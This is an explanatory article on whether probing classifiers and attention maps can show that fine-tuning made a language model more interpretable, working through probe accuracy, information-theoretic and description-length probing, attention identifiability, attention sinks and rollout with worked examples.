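# Probing classifiers and attention maps as tests of whether fine-tuning made a model more interpretable

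## Probes, attention maps, and what it means for a model to be more interpretable

Probing classifiers and attention maps are two tools for studying what happens inside a neural network. A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property, such as whether a review is favourable, from a larger model's internal activations. These activations are the numbers the larger model computes between input and output. An attention map is a picture of how strongly a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, weights each piece of a text when it updates its representation of another. Both tools came into wide use in the second half of the 2010s. They take little compute and give results that are easy to report, an accuracy score for a probe and a picture for an attention map.

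Partly for that reason, people also use them to compare models. Suppose a team fine-tunes two copies of a language model, A and B, on the same data to decide which customer reviews staff should answer. The copies differ only in their regularizer, a penalty or constraint that steers training towards some solutions over others. Both are equally accurate at the task. But a probe predicts a review's sentiment with 91% accuracy from B's activations and 86% from A's, and B's attention maps show a few strong links where A's show many weak ones. Someone on the team concludes that B is more interpretable.

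That may be true, but the two observations do not establish it. The conclusions they support depend on what each tool measures and on which of several meanings of "interpretable" the team intends.

### Inside the two copies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the smaller of the paper's two models), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. The first consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. The second, a small feed-forward network or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately.

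Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so every position carries a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

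where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. What one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them removes it. So the stream can hold material that no later step uses, and a probe may well pick it up.

Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already learned from a large body of text and continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$, the model's adjustable numbers, to lower a loss $L(\theta)$ that measures its errors. Many regularizers add a second term, so that training lowers $L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$ instead, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty $R$. Four kinds are common:

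- Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up.
- Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at each step, which stops the model from relying on any one of them; Vaswani and colleagues dropped 10% in their base model.
- Sparsity penalties charge for every nonzero weight, activation or attention weight, or for their total size, and so push many of them to zero.
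- Penalties on distance from the starting model charge for change, either in the weights themselves or in the probabilities that the model gives to its outputs.

Many settings of the weights fit the same fine-tuning data about equally well, so two copies of a model can give the same answers but differ internally. A regularizer helps to select among these settings, and it can act directly on the quantity that a tool displays. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes fine-tuning that penalises the number of nonzero attention weights. The heads then attend to a few tokens each, while performance stays close to the original. The resulting attention maps are tidy because the training objective included this penalty.

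### How probing works

The standard recipe has five steps, here with sentiment as the property.

1. Choose a property and collect labelled examples: say 2,000 reviews, each marked positive or negative.
2. Run the model on every review and store an activation vector for each, for instance the residual stream at the last token after layer 12.
3. Keep the model frozen. Nothing in the training of the probe may change the model's own weights.
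4. Train the probe on 1,600 of the stored vectors and their labels.
5. Test it on the 400 vectors that it has not seen. The share it labels correctly is the probe accuracy.

The usual choice is a linear probe,

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

in which training sets only the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$. The function $g$ turns the resulting scores into probabilities; for a numerical property it simply passes the score through. With two classes the calculation comes down to one weighted sum. Take an activation of just two numbers, $h = (0.5, -1.0)$, and a probe with weights $(2, -1)$ and offset $-0.5$. The score is $1.0 + 1.0 - 0.5 = 1.5$, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.82 that the review is positive. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Geometrically, the probe looks for a flat boundary with the positive reviews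 on one side and the negative ones on the other. Where such a boundary works on unseen examples, the property is linearly decodable. Some researchers use probes with hidden layers of their own, which can find curved boundaries but leave more doubt about whether the model or the probe did the work.

Köhn (2015) and Gupta and colleagues (2015) published perhaps the first studies of this type, on word vectors, according to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear probes to every level of image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a deep network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

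Deeper layers do not contain more information about the picture, because no layer can add information about the input that the layer before it lacked. Alain and Bengio concluded that depth puts the information into a form that a simple classifier can use, and probe accuracy measures how easily the classifier can use it. They also found that the random layers of a small, untrained network for handwritten digits cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. High probe accuracy is therefore not always a result of training.

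According to Belinkov, a probe score depends on the probe, the data used to train and test it, the model, and the model's training data. He argues that a score of 87.8 means little without a comparison, such as a randomised model or a control task with random labels. The team's comparison is better controlled than many by this standard, because the two copies share their fine-tuning data, probing data and probe design. Belinkov accepts relative claims about how extractable a property is, so the team may say that sentiment is easier to extract from B at layer 12. But step 5 scores the probe on sentiment without measuring the model's decision about who should answer the review, and B might make that decision without using sentiment.

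### How an attention map comes about

For every token, an attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ with one row per token, they enter the formula of Vaswani and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for each pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row. This gives the attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that add to 1 in every row. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask removes later positions, so each token's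 weights cover only itself and earlier tokens.

For the three tokens "not very good", an attention head might have scaled scores for "good" of 2 towards "not", 0 towards "very" and 1 towards "good" itself. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. For "very", scores of 1 towards "not" and 0 towards itself give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. "Not" has no earlier tokens, so its weight on itself is 1.

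| Updated token | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1.00 | – | – |
| very | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| good | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

An attention map is the table with each cell shaded according to its number. Another style draws lines between two columns of tokens, with heavier lines for higher weights. Vig (2019) built this style into a widely known tool in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*.

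The map covers only part of the formula. For "good", the head also computes 0.67 times the value vector of "not", plus 0.09 times that of "very", plus 0.24 times its own, and multiplies the result by another matrix before adding it to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that which tokens a head attends to is separate from what it moves from them. A dark cell between "good" and "not" shows where information came from, but not whether the head moved the negation, the position of the word or something else.

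BERT-Large, an early language model with 24 layers of 16 heads, produces 384 attention maps for every input, as Vig notes, so comparing two models also requires picking heads or averaging over them. Vig shows one head in GPT-2, an early text generator, in which each word attends to the word before it, and another that spreads its weight about evenly over the earlier words. Some heads put much of their weight on an attention sink, a token (often the first) that contributes little content. The previous-word head's map is very tidy, but its pattern follows word order alone.

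### Four meanings of "more interpretable"

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that it covered several distinct ideas. Some meant transparency, or understanding how the model works. Others meant explanations after the fact, which may be useful without revealing the mechanism. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) still found no common definition, and treated faithfulness, stability, comprehensibility and trustworthiness as separate dimensions. Comparing two fine-tuned models requires separating four meanings of interpretability.

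#### A property is easier to decode

Probe accuracy measures this, and the team has some evidence for it. But the claim covers only one property, at one layer, for one type of probe, and it doesn't establish whether the model's decisions depend on that property.

#### An explanation is more faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes a faithful explanation, which reflects how the model actually reached its output, from a plausible one, which convinces people. A plausible explanation can be entirely unfaithful. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing reasons for a model's decision, with no guarantee that those reasons had any part in it. Jacovi and Goldberg's own example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's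 reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Attention maps are easy to mistake for faithful explanations because they so often look right. Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question" followed by "She" or "He", and found a head in which "She" attends strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor". This pattern fits the text that the model went on to write, and Vig concluded that the model may encode a gender bias. But matching expectations makes the map plausible without showing that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation.

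One can treat an attention map as a claim that some tokens matter more than others, and test that claim in two ways. The first is to delete the tokens with the highest weights and see whether the decision changes. The second is to keep only those tokens and see whether the decision stays the same. Both tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. It clearly fails for a phrase like "not very good," where the effect of each word depends on the others.

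They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the model, the task and even the input. B's maps could therefore be more or less faithful than A's. A team would have to run the tests on both copies to find out, because a map can be neat without being faithful.

#### The mechanism has fewer parts

A circuit is a set of components that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on a task, and a smaller circuit leaves less to understand. The idea is close to what Lipton calls simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and the weights and work through every step in reasonable time. He adds that size can matter more than model type, so a compact neural network may be more transparent than a linear model with a huge number of inputs.

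Regularization can have a large effect on interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers while forcing most weights to exactly zero, in some cases more than 99% of them. The circuits for particular tasks became much smaller. Replacing a circuit's activations with averages broke the behaviour, while doing the same to everything outside the circuit left it intact. At a given model size, sparser models performed worse, though using larger models reduced this trade-off. The circuit experiments provide far stronger evidence than a tidy attention map, which gives no information about the MLPs and does not show which heads the task needs.

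A model with fewer parts may still have unfamiliar ones. Lipton lists an intuitive explanation for each part as a separate requirement, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that networks may compute with concepts that people have no name for. A model could have a very small circuit and still do badly on probes for every property that people have labeled.

#### People predict the model better

In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and guess what the model will output. Barez and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness as the share of outputs people guess correctly with it minus the share they guess correctly without it. The score without an explanation matters when comparing two models. If copy B flags every review that mentions a refund, people will soon predict its outputs well without seeing its attention maps. B would then be more predictable even though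 its maps hadn't helped anyone. Luo and colleagues add that comprehensibility depends on the audience, so a result for machine learning researchers may not carry over to the staff who answer the reviews.

Predicting a model is also different from doing a job better with its help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would perform better, even though the highlights don't show how the system reached its answers.

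### What the tools were for

The people who developed these tools had narrower uses in mind than ranking whole models. Alain and Bengio wanted to characterise a network's layers, follow its training and find faults in it. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability as a "side benefit" of attention in a paper about translation quality and training compute. Vig meant his tool for spotting possible bias, finding heads relevant to a task and linking neurons to behaviour, and he briefly warned that attention might have limited value for explaining individual predictions. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to show that information is present, compare layers and suggest hypotheses to test by other means. They advise against using probes to evaluate safety or to claim that a model uses what the probe finds. Their own evaluation framework rates methods and explanations, not models,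 on five dimensions.

To give a model a single score, a researcher using probes must choose the property, the layer and the type of probe, while one using attention maps must choose the inputs, the heads and a definition of tidiness. These choices can determine the result. Belinkov reports that switching to a more complex probe often leaves the ranking of two sets of activations unchanged, but that subtracting the accuracy on a control task may reverse it.

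## Mathematical arguments about what the two tools can measure

Choosing a different probe or attention head can change how A and B compare. Other limits follow from how transformers compute, so they apply whichever probe or head the team chooses.

### The data-processing argument

Under fairly weak conditions, B's activations cannot contain more information about sentiment than A's, even though probes score 91% on B and 86% on A.

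Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all reviews are positive, someone guessing a review's sentiment $T$ faces an entropy $H(T)$ of 1 bit. For someone who knows the activations $R$, the remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$. The difference is the mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing should estimate this quantity, and then proved something awkward about it. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a text $S$ can increase the information it carries about $T$. A model $f$ computes its activations from the text, so they contain at most what the text contains. Now suppose that the model is injective, which means that two different texts never produce the same activations. Then an inverse function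 $f^{-1}$ exists that recovers the text, and the inequality applies a second time:

$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;f(S)) \;\ge\; I(T;f^{-1}(f(S))) = I(T;S).$$

An injective encoder maps different inputs to different outputs, so the input can be recovered from the output. The output therefore keeps all the information about every property of the input, even if the encoder is untrained.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT is injective, meaning that it gives different sentences different vectors. They reasoned that an exact coincidence is infinitely unlikely because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves injectivity for decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. The proof treats the network as a real-analytic function of its weights, which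 is a kind of smooth function. For any two different texts, the weight settings that give both the same last-token vector then form either the entire space of settings or a set of volume zero. The paper rules out the first possibility by constructing a setting that gives the two texts different vectors. A randomly initialised model therefore gives them different vectors with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps. In billions of comparisons on six trained models, the team found no two texts with the same last-token vector.

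The proof has exceptions. Rounding the weights to low precision can create collisions, as can activation functions with kinks. The theorem also doesn't cover models trained with a regularizer that sets many weights to exactly zero, since those weights no longer come from a continuous distribution. And injectivity guarantees only that two vectors differ, though the difference may be tiny.

If the theorem covers A and B, each retains everything the reviews reveal about sentiment, as did the model before fine-tuning. The gap of five points must then have another source. The inequality that connects a probe to mutual information helps to locate it:

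$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Here $H_q$ is the cross-entropy of the probe $q$, its average loss in bits on the correct labels. Suppose the probe's loss is 0.45 bits on A and 0.35 bits on B. With $H(T) = 1$, these losses give lower bounds of 0.55 and 0.65 bits on the same amount of information. If the reviews carry 0.9 bits about sentiment, the probe on A misses 0.35 bits and the probe on B misses 0.25, so the two copies differ in how much the probe fails to extract.

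Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a researcher who wants to estimate information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. With a perfect probe, though, researchers would learn about the language and nothing about the model. Their experiments suggest that real probes are far from perfect. For eleven languages, they compared the information about parts of speech in BERT's vectors with that in fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. BERT's vectors determine the word, so they must contain at least as much of this information as fastText's. Yet the estimates for BERT were lower in six languages, by as much as 0.13 bits for Turkish, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right functions from limited data, and called for a rigorous definition of how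 easy information is to extract.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one such definition. They start from an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader without the key learns nothing from it. To capture the difference, they fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, and define

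$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The first expression is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach when it predicts $Y$ from $X$. The second is the usable information, which is how much that loss falls when the predictor receives $X$ instead of an empty input $\varnothing$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ consists of linear predictors of a numerical property, with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information is the $R^2$ of linear regression multiplied by the property's variance.

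Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow during processing. For example, activations might have two independent entries, each equally often $+1$ or $-1$, and reviews might be positive exactly when the entries match. The pair determines the sentiment, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe cannot use any of it, because every weighted sum of the entries is uncorrelated with the label. If the next layer appends the product of the two entries, a linear probe can read the sentiment from it, and the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit even though the layer has added no information about the review. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a highly nonlinear encoding has high total information but low usable information.

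Under this definition, the team's result means that B's activations at layer 12 probably contain more information about sentiment that a linear probe can use. This isn't certain because accuracy counts correct labels, while the definition uses average log loss, and the two measures can rank models differently.

The result also depends on the family of probes, so a claim that sentiment is "easier to extract" from B is incomplete without specifying that family. Enlarging the family never reduces the best achievable fit, and an unrestricted family extracts everything, so two injective copies tie under it. Any advantage B has under linear probes must therefore disappear as the probes become more powerful, and A could well lead for some families between these two extremes.

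Linear probes are partly justified in a transformer, because attention heads compute their queries, keys and values as linear maps of the residual stream after a rescaling step. But the MLPs apply nonlinear functions, so later layers can use information that no linear probe finds. Even where a linear probe succeeds, the model may read out the information along a different direction.

### Description length

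Xu and colleagues define usable information in terms of the best probe in the family, without counting how many examples it takes to find that probe. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead measures what a probe can learn from a limited amount of data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for the number of examples through data compression, and their method requires little more than training an ordinary probe several times.

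In their set-up Alice knows the activations and the labels, Bob knows only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which it gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. A confident and correct probe makes labels cheap, but Bob has no trained probe at the start. In the online code, Alice therefore sends the labels in blocks. The first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. The total length is

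$$L^{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K \;+\; \sum_{b=2}^{m} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first of $m$ blocks, $h_j$ is the activation that belongs to label $y_j$, and $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$.

The 1,600 training reviews are split into blocks that end at reviews 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. This example uses the following hypothetical average losses for the probes on each new block.

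| Labels | Training labels for the probe | Bits per label, A | Cost, A | Bits per label, B | Cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.90 | 90 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.70 | 140 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.50 | 200 | 0.45 | 180 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.40 | 320 | 0.40 | 320 |
| Total | | | 850 | | 760 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits. Both probes are equally good by the last block, so comparing their final scores would show no difference. But B's code is still 90 bits shorter, because its probes learn the pattern from fewer examples.

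Voita and Titov tested the idea on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without context, a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.7% accuracy on parts of speech and 96.3% on a control task that gave every word a fixed random tag. Judged by accuracy, the layer encodes random tags better than parts of speech. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of ten probe designs, but the code was never shorter for the random tags. The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their code lengths remained clearly different.

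In a second, variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels, so a more complicated probe directly increases the code length. For the lowest layer, this code gave 163 and 267 kilobits, close to the online results. Using a small probe and using a small training set therefore both measure the strength of the regularity that connects activations to labels.

Code length is a better measure of ease than a single accuracy score for comparing A and B, but neither shows whether the model itself uses sentiment.

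### Linear probes and the choice of axes

Suppose copy A of a model has one neuron that tracks sentiment, while copy B spreads sentiment across 500 neurons, none of which is meaningful alone. Many researchers would call A more interpretable, but a linear probe can give both copies the same score.

To see why, let $M$ be any invertible matrix and replace every activation $h$ by $h' = Mh$. For a probe with weights $W$ and offset $b$,

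$$Wh + b = (WM^{-1})\,h' + b.$$

For every linear probe on the old activations, there is a linear probe on the new ones that gives identical outputs, and vice versa. The best achievable loss, the accuracy of the best probe and the linearly usable information are therefore unchanged.

The probe from the earlier worked example had weights $(2, -1)$ and offset $-0.5$, and gave the activation $(0.5, -1.0)$ a score of 1.5. Replacing the activation's two entries with their sum and difference turns it into $(-0.5, 1.5)$. A probe with weights $(0.5, 1.5)$ and the same offset gives the new activation the same score, $-0.25 + 2.25 - 0.5 = 1.5$, even though the axes now have different meanings.

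The matrix $M$ may also stretch or shrink directions. It could shrink the sentiment direction to a thousandth of its length, and an unregularized probe would reach the same accuracy with weights a thousand times larger. The later layers have fixed weights that cannot adjust to the change, so sentiment might have almost no effect on the model's output.

All of this assumes that the probe's weights can take any value. Xu and colleagues also analyse a linear family with a cap on the size of the weights, where the argument fails because $WM^{-1}$ may exceed the cap. Most practical probes restrict the weights in some way, for instance through a ridge probe's penalty on squared weights or by stopping training early, so their scores depend on the scale of the activations. If weight decay during fine-tuning made B's activations smaller overall, a ridge probe with a fixed penalty could score lower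 on B even though sentiment was just as linearly decodable.

Even a ridge probe, which penalizes the sum of its squared weights, cannot detect whether features line up with neurons. Rotating the activations and the probe's weights together leaves the predictions and the penalty unchanged, so the score stays the same. Detecting alignment requires a method whose results depend on the individual axes, such as a probe with a penalty on the absolute size of each weight or a detector that tests neurons one at a time.

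### Attention weights and contributions

An attention weight is only one of two factors in what a token adds to a head's output. Written out for position $i$, the output is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O.$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight on token $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is that token's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. Suppose a head gives weight 0.9 to a token whose transformed vector has length 0.05, and weight 0.1 to a token whose transformed vector has length 2. The first token contributes a vector of length $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$, and the second contributes a vector of length $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The first token has nine times the second's weight on the attention map, but the vector it adds to the output is less than a quarter as long.

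Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed plotting $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$, the length of the transformed input vector $f(x_j)$ after weighting, instead of the attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ alone. They compared the two measures in BERT on 992 Wikipedia sequences. Judged by weights alone, BERT appeared to concentrate on punctuation and on the special markers added to its input, but these tokens contributed little by the new measure. For the marker that separates two passages, the weight and the length of $f(x_j)$ had a rank correlation of −0.69, so higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors. Frequent words also contributed less, mainly because their vectors were shorter and hardly at all because of their weights.

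The effect varies greatly by token type. For ordinary words, the correlation between weight and length was only −0.06, and lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average, so the weight is a rough guide to size for these words. The weight is most misleading for the tokens that dominate many attention maps.

Length is also an incomplete measure, because two contributions of equal length and opposite direction cancel out, and a long one may point in a direction that has no effect on later layers. The correction matters for A and B because fine-tuning changes value vectors as well as attention weights. If a penalty makes B's attention weights more concentrated, the optimiser can adjust the vector lengths in response, which could leave the contributions much as they were.

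### Different weights, same output

A head's output and value vectors often don't determine its attention weights. For example, if three tokens have value vectors that are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give $0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2$, and weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give $0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2$. The middle token has the largest weight in the first map and the smallest in the second, but the rest of the model receives the same number from the head in both cases.

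Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens generally for long inputs. Collect the transformed value vectors of all $d_s$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $T$, so that the head's output is $AT$, where $A$ contains the attention weights. A change $\tilde{a}$ to one row of weights has no effect on the output if it meets two conditions:

$$\tilde{a}\,T = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde{a}\,\mathbf{1} = 0.$$

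The first condition keeps the output the same, and the second keeps the sum of the weights at 1. Since value vectors have $d_v$ entries, the rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, and the two conditions together impose at most $d_v + 1$ independent constraints on $d_s$ numbers. That leaves at least $d_s - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can change. For an input of 512 tokens and value vectors of 64 entries, this lower bound is $512 - 64 - 1 = 447$.

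Weights must also stay positive. The softmax never produces an exact zero, so a small enough step is always allowed, but the possible steps can be tiny where a row puts nearly all its weight on one token. With 64-entry values, the formula guarantees some freedom only for reviews of at least 66 tokens, and in a left-to-right model the count for each position includes only the tokens up to that point.

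To fix this, Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention*, which subtracts from the weights the part that $T$ maps to zero. In BERT, it matched the raw weights exactly on inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as inputs grew longer. It also lacked the raw weights' peak on the separator marker in the middle layers, which fits what Kobayashi and colleagues found with a different method. However, effective attention can include negative values, so it can't be read as a set of shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a correction that remains a probability distribution.

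In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that Brunner and colleagues considered how a head uses its attention weights but not how it computes them. Alternative weights that would give the same output are irrelevant if no queries and keys could produce them. The scores that enter the softmax come from the product $QK^\top$, whose rank is at most the key size $d_k$, usually 64. To test how many alternatives this limit excludes, Bhardwaj and colleagues built 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each of a set of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. All of the matrices met the conditions of Brunner and colleagues but required scores of rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

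The restriction matters because, with the keys fixed, a row of weights depends only on the 64 entries of its query, and keeping the output unchanged imposes about 64 equations. In general, that leaves at most isolated alternatives, whereas the earlier count allowed 447 continuous directions. But the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, because random matrices almost always have full rank, so random sampling would miss low-rank alternatives even if many existed. Bhardwaj and colleagues accordingly postulate that smaller keys make the weights more identifiable, and concede that the weights can still fail to be unique.

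Their reply is weaker when the comparison is between two models. Models A and B can differ in their queries, keys and values at once, which means far more can change without altering a head's output. B's attention map could therefore be sharper than A's even for a head that produces the same output in both.

Changing the model's design can also remove the ambiguity. Bhardwaj and colleagues enlarged the value vectors to 512 entries and summed the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. In a one-layer model, this kept the attention weights unique for inputs of up to about 380 tokens. The design performed about as well as the standard one or better on most of the ten text classification datasets tested, though the models were small and trained from scratch.

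### Why attention sinks form

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink as a token that receives an extremely high attention weight but contains little information itself. A token that receives a high weight because it is informative is therefore not a sink. Typical sinks are the first token of a text, punctuation and other delimiters, and BERT's special markers.

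The usual explanation is that the softmax forces a head's weights to add to 1 at every position, whether or not the text contains anything relevant to that head. For example, a head that copies information about negation has nothing to copy at most positions in a review, so its best output there would be zero. The head cannot set all its weights to zero, but it can produce an output close to zero by putting 0.98 of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. This explanation predicts the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found for tokens with large weights.

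Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax transformers can solve one kind of task only by forming attention sinks. Each sequence in the task begins with a fixed marker and contains one trigger token at a random place. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker, and at every other position it must output zero.

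The proof for a single layer works by contradiction. Suppose that at some position without a trigger, a noticeable share of the attention weight falls on ordinary tokens. The output there must still be almost zero, so the value vectors of those tokens must be almost zero. But the model uses the same value vectors to compute the average at the trigger position. If these are almost zero, two sequences with clearly different averages receive nearly the same output, and the model fails the task. So a model with small enough error must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention weight on the opening marker at every position without a trigger.

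The theorem rests on strict assumptions that the worst-case error is close to zero and that the layers contain attention but no MLPs. For models with several layers, the theorem is weaker and guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at one or more positions. Ran-Milo also showed that a head can solve the same task without any sink if it replaces the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to add to 1. In experiments on sequences of 16 tokens, softmax models developed strong sinks and ReLU models developed none. The requirement that weights add to 1 thus causes the sink in this task. The result does not establish how many heads in a large language model perform tasks of this type, though Ran-Milo points to published examples in Gemma 7B and Llama 2-7B.

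Sinks complicate the team's reading of B's maps. A row with 0.98 of its weight on one token is almost as sparse as possible. If fine-tuning led more of B's heads to do nothing on most inputs, B's maps would show fewer and stronger links and look more concentrated by any measure. A regularizer that penalises attention to the first token could have the opposite effect. Ran-Milo expects such penalties either to impair the head's ability to output nothing or to move the sink to another position, head or layer, where a researcher may no longer recognise it.

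### From positions back to words

In the first layer, each position still holds one token, so the edges of an attention map connect individual tokens. In every later layer, they connect vectors in which earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens.

Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT mixes information across tokens, using gradients, which indicate how strongly a small change in each input token affects a later vector. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. A linear map could still identify the original token for 93% of the last layer's vectors. A word may therefore be easy to recover from a position that is mostly influenced by other tokens, as the data-processing argument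 would lead us to expect. When a head attends strongly to "refund" at layer 10, it is attending to the vector at that word's position, and the information it collects there may be quite different from the word itself.

Attention rollout is an attempt to trace the links back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights over all heads in a layer to get one matrix $W_{\text{att}}$. They then account for the residual stream by adding the identity matrix $I$ and rescaling:

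$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_{\text{att},\ell} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1.$$

Multiplying the matrices is the same as multiplying the weights along each path from a late position back to an input token, then adding up the products.

The attention map for "not very good" can serve as an example if we assume that the model has one head per layer and the same map in each. Adjusting for the residual stream changes the row for "good" from 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 to 0.335, 0.045 and 0.62. Over two layers, the rollout gives "not" 0.56, "very" 0.06 and "good" 0.38. Over twelve layers, "not" receives 0.99, mostly because it is the first token, rather than because it is a negation. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so weight that reaches it stays there, and each further layer adds more. Abnar and Zuidema developed the method for models without this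 restriction, and they warn that in models with it, the method will favour early tokens unless the user corrects for how many tokens each position can attend to.

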